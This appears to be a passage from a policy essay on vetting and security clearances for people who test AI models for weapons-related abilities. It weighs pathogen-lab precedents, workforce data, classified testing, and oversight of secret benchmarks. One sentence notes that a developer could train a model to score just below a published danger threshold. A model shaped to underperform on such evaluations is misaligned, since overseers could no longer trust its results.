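After the FBI named Ivins, the government considered requiring a national personnel reliability programme for everyone who handles select agents. Nuclear and chemical weapons sites already had such programmes, which can combine a security clearance with psychological tests, drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and constant monitoring. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and the board replied in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that such a programme was "unnecessary at this time".

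The board thought that psychological tests could often detect a major mental illness, but that identifying malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Clearance investigators look for debts, affairs and foreign contacts that might expose someone to blackmail or bribery, but plenty of people have all three and never betray anyone. The board also thought credit checks would be close to meaningless in a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. It found no objective way to use any of this information to decide whether someone was reliable.

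The board also expected the programme to harm research. Talented young scientists could choose a field with less intrusive rules, and research might move out of universities or abroad. That would slow work on vaccines and treatments, and the board thought the resulting harm to public health and security could exceed the harm from insiders. It preferred to keep and improve the FBI's check, for instance by covering domestic terrorism, and to rely on laboratory leaders who know their staff well enough to notice when something is wrong.

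The National Research Council committee reached much the same view later that year. It found no "silver bullet" among the available tests. Honesty tests predict ordinary misconduct at work, such as theft, but nobody had shown that they predict espionage or terrorism, and research on terrorists has mostly found them psychologically normal. The committee recommended training colleagues to recognise the signs people usually give before they do harm, and providing trusted ways to report a problem. Pilots have a scheme of this kind, in which union volunteers deal confidentially with concerns about a colleague and keep no written records.

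According to the committee's figures, the select-agent programme had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192. Of those rejected, 58 appealed and 22 won. An appeal could succeed only by showing a factual error, so at least one rejection in nine was wrong, even though the check just compares people with a list. The committee wanted appeals to consider the circumstances of an offence as well, as they do for security clearances.

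Others drew the opposite lesson from the anthrax letters. According to Rutgers NJMS, a federal working group recommended more frequent screening, random drug tests, closer monitoring of researchers' physical and mental health, and tighter scrutiny of foreign nationals. The government took a middle course, and since 2012 it has required suitability assessments for access to the most dangerous agents.

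The board's case has a weakness. The government had not briefed the board on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, and it judged the value of clearances two years before the public learned how much a diligent investigator could have found out about Ivins. A lack of evidence that reliability programmes work is also different from evidence that they fail. Still, the 2011 panel added only one case, in which the clue reached an existing clearance system and no one acted on it. The most widely shared finding is about colleagues, who noticed something in both the Ivins and Teixeira cases. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) argues that heavy surveillance could make colleagues less likely to speak up.

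### Do rare catastrophes justify many wrong exclusions?

Supporters of strict vetting can accept these figures and still argue that turning away 100 evaluators is worth it to stop one person who might start an epidemic. The anthrax letters show how much harm one attacker can do with a few envelopes. Besides the deaths, some 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and the Postal Service closed a sorting centre in Washington for more than two years and one in New Jersey for more than three.

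The reply holds up well under some numbers, which are again only illustrative. Suppose that excluding an honest evaluator costs $200,000 in lost work and recruitment, so that 100 exclusions cost $20 million, and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. The screen is then worth its cost if the malicious evaluator it catches had more than a 1 in 500 chance of carrying out the attack using what the job provided. Many people would think a risk of that size worth paying to remove.

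But evaluators are also there to prevent catastrophes. If losing 100 of them raised the chance that a company would unknowingly release a dangerous model by 1 in 500, and an attack of the same size followed, the gain from vetting would disappear. The biosecurity board's argument about vaccine research applies here too. If the calculation includes a very large harm that vetting might prevent, it must also include the chance that vetting leads to one.

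Whether it makes sense to exclude people on weak grounds depends on how easily the employer can replace them. A company running an uplift trial could turn away 100 volunteers this way with little harm beyond the unfairness to them, but it might need months to replace one expert on plant toxins. The National Research Council committee raised this concern about pathogen research, and added that a rejected expert remains part of a small professional community, now with a grievance. So the catastrophe argument is strongest for volunteers, who currently get the least vetting, and weaker for scarce specialists, who already know much of what the model could tell them.

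### What if a comparable model is already public?

Vetting evaluators helps only if being an evaluator gives a malicious person something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. NSABB raised a similar point about pathogens, noting that most select agents occur in nature, so even perfect laboratory security would remove only part of the risk.

The anthrax case suggests some caution about that argument. Anthrax bacteria live in soil, but the letters contained the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and which nobody has recorded in a natural outbreak since. The sender used a laboratory strain, presumably because finding a good one outdoors takes skill and luck. Downloading a model takes neither, so if a developer has published the weights of a model as capable as the one being tested, anyone can copy it, train away its refusals and use it in private. Vetting the testers then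 protects very little.

When a comparable model sits behind a company's filters, an evaluator may be able to switch them off, which the public can't do. This difference matters more the better the filters work, but they did little to hinder most of the novices in Zhang's study.

Vetting also protects for only a limited time, because a malicious evaluator's advantage shrinks as models the public can download catch up with the tested one. If the 90-day Chinese lag estimated in the cryptography dispute also held for weapons-related abilities, and Chinese developers published their weights, vetting would provide about three months of protection for each model. It might then be worth starting the clearance process only for permanent staff, who will see each new model.

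Answer keys and expert scores stay useful to a thief for longer, because they become less useful only when public models are so reliable that nobody needs to check the models' answers. The case for vetting the people who hold the key is therefore stronger than the case for vetting everyone who questions the model.

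## Which experts would a clearance requirement exclude, and which would it bring in?

A clearance requirement would exclude many more evaluators than adjudicators ever reject, because most of those excluded would never reach an investigation. Some can't apply, some would choose not to, some work for organisations that nobody will sponsor, and some would get their clearance months after the test had finished. The requirement would bring in a smaller group of people who know from government work how weapons are made and who rarely speak freely in unclassified tests.

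### Who drops out

Security clearances are for American citizens. Non-citizens can get only a narrow authorisation that covers one project at a time, so a clearance requirement would exclude even a permanent resident who had run a toxin laboratory in Ohio for twenty years.

Citizens with relatives abroad can apply for a clearance, but some won't want to. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe a series of high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in America, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42% of university researchers who identify as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. It is a lot to ask someone in that position to give federal investigators a list of foreign relatives and contacts for a few days of grading a model's answers.

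Academics would also lose some freedom to publish. A cleared person signs a lifelong secrecy agreement and may have to show the government later writing on the subject before publishing it. That is a bad deal for a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary contract after the doctorate, who needs papers to get a permanent job. Nobody has counted how many biologists would refuse clearance. Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security* that after the laws of 2001 and 2002 restricted access to dangerous pathogens, more than one prominent scientist announced that they would abandon the research rather than comply, but a few announcements aren't enough to estimate the share who would refuse.

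Nobody will sponsor a small nonprofit for a facility clearance unless it has classified work to do, and wanting to test a company's unclassified model doesn't count. Its staff can't solve this problem individually.

A clearance requirement could also exclude experts whom a tester needs at short notice. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a model before release, down from weeks. A Secret clearance takes more than six months on average. Testers can't easily ask a developer to wait, because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios.

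### How many of the experts are foreign?

According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, roughly 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers were born abroad. But many of them have become citizens and can apply for a clearance, so that figure overstates how many people a clearance requirement would exclude. Visa status is a better guide, and the government publishes data on it for new PhDs and postdocs.

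| Group in the United States | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| New doctorates in computing, 2024 | 61% | Temporary visas |
| New doctorates in engineering, 2024 | 54% | Temporary visas |
| New doctorates in mathematics and statistics, 2024 | 51% | Temporary visas |
| New doctorates in biology, 2024 | about 25% | Temporary visas |
| Postdocs in science, engineering and health, 2024 | 58% | Temporary visas |
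| Leading AI researchers at US institutions, 2019 | 69% | First degree outside the United States |

The first three rows come from *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, an annual census of new research doctorates by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. The biology figure combines two counts. Universities awarded 6,996 biology doctorates to citizens and permanent residents and 2,383 to people on temporary visas, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*.

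Biology looks much less dependent on foreigners than computing, except among postdocs, who do much of the hands-on laboratory work. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) counts a record 69,877 postdocs across science, engineering and health, of whom 40,746 (58%) held temporary visas. It doesn't give a separate visa figure for the 20,234 biologists among them, but NCSES found the same share in the neighbouring field of biological and biomedical engineering in 2023. *Postdoctoral Appointees* (2025), from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, gives 56% for all the sciences that year.

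These shares are imperfect estimates of how many evaluators would be excluded. NCSES counts permanent residents together with citizens, though they can't normally get clearances, which makes the excluded share look too small. But the shares cover new graduates, and evaluators want people with experience, some of whom have had time to become citizens, which makes the excluded share look too large. Most foreign graduates stay in the country long enough for an evaluator to hire them. Of 44,450 temporary-visa holders who finished science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 were living in the United States in 2023, according to Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering Talent*.

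In AI, Sheehan and Zhuang sampled 675 researchers with papers accepted at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Of those then working at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. A first degree is only a rough sign of where someone comes from and doesn't show their current citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang also traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at American institutions and found that 87 were still at one six years later. Some of those 87 have presumably become US citizens and could apply for clearance, but an adjudicator would then consider their parents in China.

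Company staff do most of the testing of AI models, so a requirement that covered every evaluator would also apply to the developers' own employees. Metz and Tan (2025) reported from an internal memo, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, that the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants and that seven were born in China.

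### What would happen to 100 specialists?

Suppose 100 people in the United States know enough to write or grade questions that test AI models for weapons-related abilities, and the government then requires a clearance. The table follows three such groups, which have the citizenship profiles of new biology doctorates, postdocs and new computing doctorates, respectively. The first loss is based on data, and the other three percentages are assumptions.

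| Step | Like new biology doctorates | Like postdocs | Like new computing doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified specialists | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left after removing temporary-visa holders (25%, 58%, 61%) | 75 | 42 | 39 |
| Left after 20% refuse the secrecy terms or the investigation (assumed) | 60 | 34 | 31 |
| Left after 25% find no sponsor (assumed) | 45 | 25 | 23 |
| Left after 5% are refused or give up waiting (assumed) | 43 | 24 | 22 |

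If the three assumed losses were half as large, 58 of the first group would remain instead of 43. If the government sponsored everyone who wanted a clearance, 57 would remain. Sponsorship would help the other two groups much less, because the citizenship requirement has already excluded most of them. The order of the steps makes the later ones look slightly less restrictive than they are, since some of the excluded visa holders would also have refused the terms or lacked a sponsor.

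An FBI check like the one for laboratory staff would exclude almost nobody. About one applicant in 230 fails that check, so a group of 100 would probably lose one person at most.

Whether 43 is enough depends on the subject. A company that needs a dozen biologists to grade answers could find them among 43. But if only six people in the country know a certain toxin well, the same percentages would leave two or three, and one of them may be unavailable.

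The result is much worse for a test that starts next week, because almost nobody without a clearance can get one in time. If five of the 100 experts already hold a clearance, the evaluator has only those five, although the other 38 might be available by the summer.

### What happened after the pathogen laws

No government has yet required clearances for AI evaluators, so the closest evidence comes from pathogen research. The laws passed after the anthrax letters introduced the FBI check and required laboratories to register and secure the pathogens they held. In 2010, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how these laws had affected the research.

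They counted papers on two regulated organisms, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, leaving out publications that don't involve handling organisms, such as review articles. They matched the papers to grants recorded in two databases of federal research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections and that the laws didn't cover. Changes that affected all of microbiology should show up in *Klebsiella* research too.

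Morse gives the results as papers per million dollars of funding. The cost per paper and the last column follow from his figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | After | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

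Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole rise in the cost of anthrax and Ebola research. Dividing out the *Klebsiella* increase leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as expected and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

The laws didn't shrink the field. The number of papers per year rose markedly, helped by a large increase in funding. New scientists joined, but many soon left, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. More institutions took part, and a few approved laboratories did not come to control everyone else's access to the work.

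Papers with both American and foreign authors became more common for Ebola. They became rarer for anthrax, but only in research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, which is odd if the rules on possession were the cause. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a news article in The Scientist, that American laboratories collaborated less with foreign ones on both organisms, but the study found a decline only in that part of anthrax research.

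Grant quotes Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, who waited about a month for access to its highest-containment rooms when she arrived in 1998. By 2010, newcomers there waited six to nine months for access to even the second-highest level. The Army required psychological and medical tests beyond the federal rules, so the laboratory's vetting was closer to a security clearance than vetting at most laboratories.

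The study can't show how much of the rise in cost per paper came from vetting, though, because the laws introduced fences, guards, cameras, inventories and forms at the same time as the FBI check. Morse adds that the research itself changed. Studies with live animals in high-containment rooms cost far more than bench work, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding that arrives quickly also tends to go to buildings and staff before it leads to papers, so some fall in papers per dollar was likely under any rules.

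Morse isn't a neutral judge. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to run the select-agent programme, and co-chaired the committee behind the original 1996 rules. But a survey he cites suggests that scientists don't resent all vetting. In it, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. Many did worry that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. In a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, researchers complained mainly about cost, paperwork and barriers to working with foreign colleagues. So the pathogen laws are weak evidence against a quick check of records. They are better evidence of what happens when a government imposes many procedures on a field, as it would if it moved AI testing into cleared facilities.

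Later work suggests the same but doesn't settle the question. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, interviewed researchers, safety staff and companies about the select-agent rules. Many institutions had limited the number of people in their programmes and cut back on visiting scientists to save on personnel security. Slow vetting had made hiring difficult, which contributed to some institutions' decisions to give up the research. Some interviewees found the personnel checks intrusive. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and say that little if any quantitative data exists on these indirect losses.

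At the end of 2012, when the suitability assessments for the most dangerous agents were new, the programme had more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 approved people, by Morse's count. By the end of 2024 it had 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people. The drop of about a third in approved people is consistent with the rules driving institutions out, but changes to the list of agents, mergers and the end of the post-2001 funding boom could also have caused it, and no study has separated these causes.

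Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) raise the same worry about export law in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*. They suspect that rules against the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk of them. For AI evaluators, the equivalent worry is that a test with fewer experts will miss an ability that a larger panel would have found.

### What cleared experts know

The case against clearances is weaker for nuclear and some biological questions. Some of the people who best understand how weapons are made already have clearances, because they learned it from governments.

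Much of the difficulty in making a biological or chemical weapon comes after the published science, in producing enough of the material, keeping it potent and spreading it. Governments learned about these steps from their own weapons programmes and from spying on other countries', and kept much of what they learned secret. A university virologist who grades a model's plan can tell whether the virology is right, but may not know whether the production stage would work. She could give a high score to a plan that would fail in the first week, or overlook a dull remark about drying that solves the plan's hardest problem.

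A cleared expert might catch both errors but would have trouble saying so in an unclassified test, because explaining why an answer is wrong can reveal the right one. Even a score alone can confirm that the model has guessed a secret. A cautious expert would use only public information or decline the invitation, and the test would then lose the knowledge that made the expert worth inviting.

The Department of Energy has many of the experts a clearance requirement would bring in. A 2024 submission by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, describes the department's plan to build AI models for science with its classified data and workforce. The department was already testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and AI developers already depend on its experts to test for nuclear risks.

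In biology, the cleared pool is smaller and older. Gerald Epstein, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, once told Congress that classified research was "a much smaller portion" of American biodefence than many people suspected, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States gave up its offensive biological programme in 1969, and someone who worked in it at 25 that year is now in their eighties. Today's cleared biologists know the programme mostly from its archives. They can also draw on intelligence about other countries and any secret defensive research. This knowledge is valuable for judging whether a model could help someone repeat a known method, but it may be less useful for judging a new one, such as a design for an altered toxin. The relevant skill there belongs to people who do protein design now, many of them on visas.

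A broad pool of experts also matters for scoring. The chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed widely, and an average of such ratings means little unless the panel is large.

RAND, a defence research institute with many cleared staff, chose not to use clearances or classified information in its study of whether AI models could help plan a biological attack (RAND, 2024). It noted that other observers had called for testers with clearances. Working without them or classified information allowed RAND to publish the results, but it also meant that nobody could grade the plans against classified information about what works.

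Developers don't need a legal requirement to hire people with this kind of experience. Signature Science, an American contractor, advertises specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats for AI evaluations, though an advertisement isn't evidence of quality.

A clearance requirement doesn't by itself let cleared weapons experts share what they know. They need a secure room and colleagues with the same access, and the government can arrange this while leaving unclassified tests open to everyone else, as it did for the nuclear tests of Anthropic's models. The better argument for compulsory clearances is that companies wouldn't otherwise bother with classified testing. It is slow, and a firm that can publish a respectable result from its own panel has little reason to seek a harsher one from people who won't explain how they reached it. But a rule requiring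 companies to submit to a classified test would address that problem without barring uncleared virologists from the unclassified one.

### Allies don't count automatically

A British government scientist who has passed developed vetting doesn't automatically hold an American clearance. Governments share classified information under agreements with each other and confirm clearances case by case, so an American official can't share anything on the scientist's word alone. Once the clearance is confirmed, the scientist's access depends on what the US government will release to the UK.

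Australia does not automatically recognise security clearances from its close allies in the Five Eyes, which include Britain and the United States. According to AGSVA's *Security Clearances for Non Australian Citizens* (2024), a factsheet from the government's vetting agency, a clearance from another member may be eligible for recognition, but the person's Australian sponsor has to request it. Once the person has a waiver of the citizenship rule, the agency asks the foreign government to confirm that the clearance is current. This is much quicker than vetting the person from scratch, but it still requires a sponsor willing to do the paperwork.

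AUKUS, the pact under which Australia, Britain and the United States share submarine and other military technology, has tried to go further. An American rule change in 2024 let certain dual nationals of Britain and Australia receive classified defence articles without a separate export licence, subject to restrictions, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade* explains. The change did not affect clearance requirements. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that a web of regulations was still hindering the pact, according to Salem's *State Dept* (2026). In May a question in the British Parliament asked what progress the government had made on mutual recognition of clearances for AUKUS work. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, said that Britain remained fully committed to the pact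 (Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026)). The three governments have not finished this work despite building submarines together, so mutual recognition of clearances for AI evaluators is unlikely soon.

France belongs to neither arrangement. A French evaluator would depend on the one-project American authorisation or on a special agreement between the two governments.

Recognising these countries' clearances would help few of the foreign experts already in America. Of about 19,400 people on temporary visas who earned American doctorates in 2024, 153 came from Germany, 147 from Britain, 110 from France and 48 from Australia, or 2.4% in total, according to NCSES's *Top 40 countries or economies of origin of temporary visa holders*. The citizenship rule excludes 25 of every 100 biologists, and if biology resembles other fields, admitting all four nationalities would bring back fewer than one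 of those 25. Nearly half of the previous year's group came from China or India, according to NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* (2025), and the United States is unlikely to recognise a Chinese clearance.

Recognition of existing vetting matters far more for experts who work abroad, especially in Britain. The AI Security Institute there has tested dozens of models, many of them American. The British government has vetted the institute's staff by its own standards. If Congress required an American clearance, without exceptions, for everyone who tests an American model for weapons-related abilities, most of the institute's staff would lose access to the models they know best.

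## What happens to trust in test results when only cleared people see them?

When a test is classified, cleared evaluators can publish only what officials release, outsiders cannot repeat it, and the government can revoke the evaluators' clearance. Most scientists and the public then have to take the result on trust. The United States made much more of its AI testing secret in 2026, so there is now a record of how this works in practice.

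### What an evaluator gives up

RAND's researchers worked without clearances so that they could publish their study of biological attack planning. An evaluator on a classified test can't choose to publish her findings. If she concludes that a model is dangerous or that the test is poor, officials decide how much of her conclusion to release.

Outsiders need to be able to check a test because a single score can mislead. Suppose a classified benchmark has 50 cyber tasks and officials treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least half. A model that solves 27 would count as dangerous, but with so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 68%. A statistician could point this out if officials published the score and the number of tasks, but without those figures, nobody outside can tell a clear result from a borderline one.

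Governments sometimes withdraw clearances for reasons that have little to do with keeping secrets. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the federal cybersecurity agency and had contradicted the president's claims about the 2020 election. In the same memorandum, Trump suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, and Krebs left about a week later. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022.

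Only the American government can grant an American clearance, so an evaluator who loses hers cannot apply elsewhere. A private evaluator also depends on goodwill, since a company can decline to invite a critic back, but she can still test another company's model. Readers who know this may doubt a cleared evaluator's reassuring result even when she honestly believes it.

Vetting doesn't have to damage trust in test results. Scientists who pass the FBI's check to work with anthrax still publish papers about it, and Britain's AI Security Institute puts some of its staff through the highest level of vetting and still publishes assessments of models. Trust suffers mostly when the work is classified or officials control what gets published. A clearance requirement makes both more likely, because people usually get clearances to see classified material.

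### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the small testing centre at NIST, then still called CAISI, and that officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Journal's account, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those who gave the instruction. The report came a week after President Trump signed the order for a classified cyber benchmark, which some officials thought gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

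The centre had little power to resist. In April the White House had removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor held the job for only a few months. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

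Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, arguing that the centre's research helps American developers of models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 13 August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and the removals by 1 September. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

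The Associated Press reported then that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it has stopped publishing only some of it. On 17 July the centre released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The centre and its British counterpart also published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

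In early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications included an item on a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and several pieces of guidance, but no assessment devoted to an American model since June. In 2024 the centre's predecessor and the British institute jointly published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The public reports now include American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

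There is a fair reason to publish test results for GLM-5.2 but not for an unreleased American model. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so anyone could find out what it would help with, while a report on the American model might tell attackers something new. But that reason no longer applies once the American model is on sale. If the government publishes weaknesses only in foreign products, readers can't tell whether its silence about domestic ones means that they passed.

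According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that might threaten national security. Its reports stopped because officials told it to stop, which did not require classification. Letting evaluators work without clearance would therefore not guarantee that the public hears from them, at least when they work for the government.

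### The unpublished framework

The rules for testing American models before release are less public than the results. In August the White House decided to show its voluntary framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. As a result, researchers, American allies and other companies did not know the terms. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner and get early access to models.

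Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its complaint referred to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

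Within two weeks, the White House's science office released the first records, 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

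On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. The table is based on the government's index of the withheld records, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Dates | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
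|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government discussions |
| A draft of the executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 24 May | 7 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

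The earliest message about trusted partners predates the framework by more than a month, so officials were telling companies who could have a model before they had finished writing the rules.

The national security ground is puzzling. It lets the government withhold a record only if it has properly classified it, yet officials went through the framework with companies in August, and the 28 messages were addressed to AI companies. Perhaps everyone who saw these records held a clearance, or officials described only the unclassified parts in the meetings. A judge might also find some of the classification excessive. The public can't tell which explanation is right, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question by 6 November.

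### Reasons for keeping a test secret

The strongest reasons for secrecy concern the test itself. A cyber benchmark is a collection of flawed systems with working attacks on them, so a published copy would be useful to an attacker. Even a summary of the attacks might reveal to a foreign intelligence service which ones the United States can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this reason while criticising almost everything else about the arrangement. If the threshold were published, a developer could also avoid extra scrutiny by training a model to score just below it.

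Secrecy also protects a test's accuracy. Developers train models on much of the internet, so a model may have already seen a public test's questions and answers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. The paper adds that AI tests leak more easily than school exams. A student forgets most of the questions, but an evaluator who tests a model through a company's servers sends the company every question in full, and the company may keep a copy.

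One proposed solution is for a benchmark's makers to keep its questions, answers and scoring rules private but publish what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, already works this way. The College Board guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST has long done something similar for face recognition software. It keeps its test images secret, often even after a test has ended, and publishes detailed results for each product.

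This would let officials keep every task in the NSA's benchmark and the threshold secret while telling the public what kinds of attack the tasks cover, how many tasks there are, how much scores vary between runs and how human experts do on the same tasks. NIST is already publishing some of the design for weapons-related tests. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

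The scheme suits weapons tests less well than exams. The College Board can check whether students' scores predicted how they did in college, but nobody can check a bioweapons benchmark against real attacks. The evidence would have to come from substitutes, such as trials in which novices try harmless laboratory tasks. Publishing a test's design can also be hazardous. If half the questions in a published outline concerned one stage of producing an agent, a reader would learn which stage the government considers hardest.

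Truong and colleagues also rate how much people trust each organisation that runs a test. They rate NIST's face recognition test high because NIST is neutral and has government backing, and Scale AI's private leaderboard lower because a company runs it. If they are right, a test's content can stay secret with little loss of trust as long as people believe that whoever runs it has no stake in the score. The White House's treatment of the testing centre has made that harder to believe of NIST.

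### Who checks the NSA?

The NSA was never neutral in the way NIST was, since it both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal by Mingyan Liu that the Federation of American Scientists published on 9 October 2026, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, "with no outside validation". If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, nobody outside the process has the expertise to notice.

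Liu's remedy keeps the test classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standard independently. These are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, and the proposal names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
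- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, so nobody would have to wait half a year for clearances. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that outside assessors have checked.

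Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish the criteria an organisation must meet to be a trusted partner. This seems easy to accept. The government says it withheld the partners' names partly because they come from companies' confidential customer lists, and publishing the criteria would reveal no names.

The first part would improve the test more than it would improve public confidence. The centres are independent of AI developers but not of the government, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that called the benchmark bad would be criticising its own funder. Foreign governments might not be reassured either. Hickok doubts that many of them would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their own use, and a secret assessment by another American contractor would probably not change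 their minds.

### How classified science reviews itself

Cleared scientists review each other's work, and the best-developed example is in nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought Los Alamos needed a competitor. The two laboratories have designed rival warheads ever since, and each has its own computer models.

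The arrangement became more important after the last American nuclear explosion, in September 1992. Since then the laboratories have had to use simulations, smaller experiments and inspections of dismantled warheads to judge whether ageing weapons still work. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, report on the weapons in their care. Federal law requires each director to set up a "red team" that includes experts from the other laboratories to challenge the assessment, and the findings go to the president and Congress.

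Peer review between weapons laboratories works because the reviewers see everything the designers see, understand it equally well and take professional pride in finding mistakes. For AI, two cleared teams, perhaps one at the NSA and one at a national laboratory, could each write a test for the same model and then look for flaws in the other's. A single team with a single benchmark has no rival to do this. The laboratories' system also has limits, because both laboratories depend on the same budget and neither benefits if Congress concludes that the country needs fewer weapons scientists.

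Outsiders with clearances can make secret results easier to trust. In 2006, a dispute over whether the United States needed a new factory for plutonium cores depended partly on how quickly the existing cores age. The two nuclear weapons design laboratories studied the question, and their work was reviewed by JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who hold clearances and advise the government. JASON concluded that most types of core would last at least a century. The government published that conclusion in an unclassified summary, so even members of Congress who couldn't follow the physics could use it in the debate.

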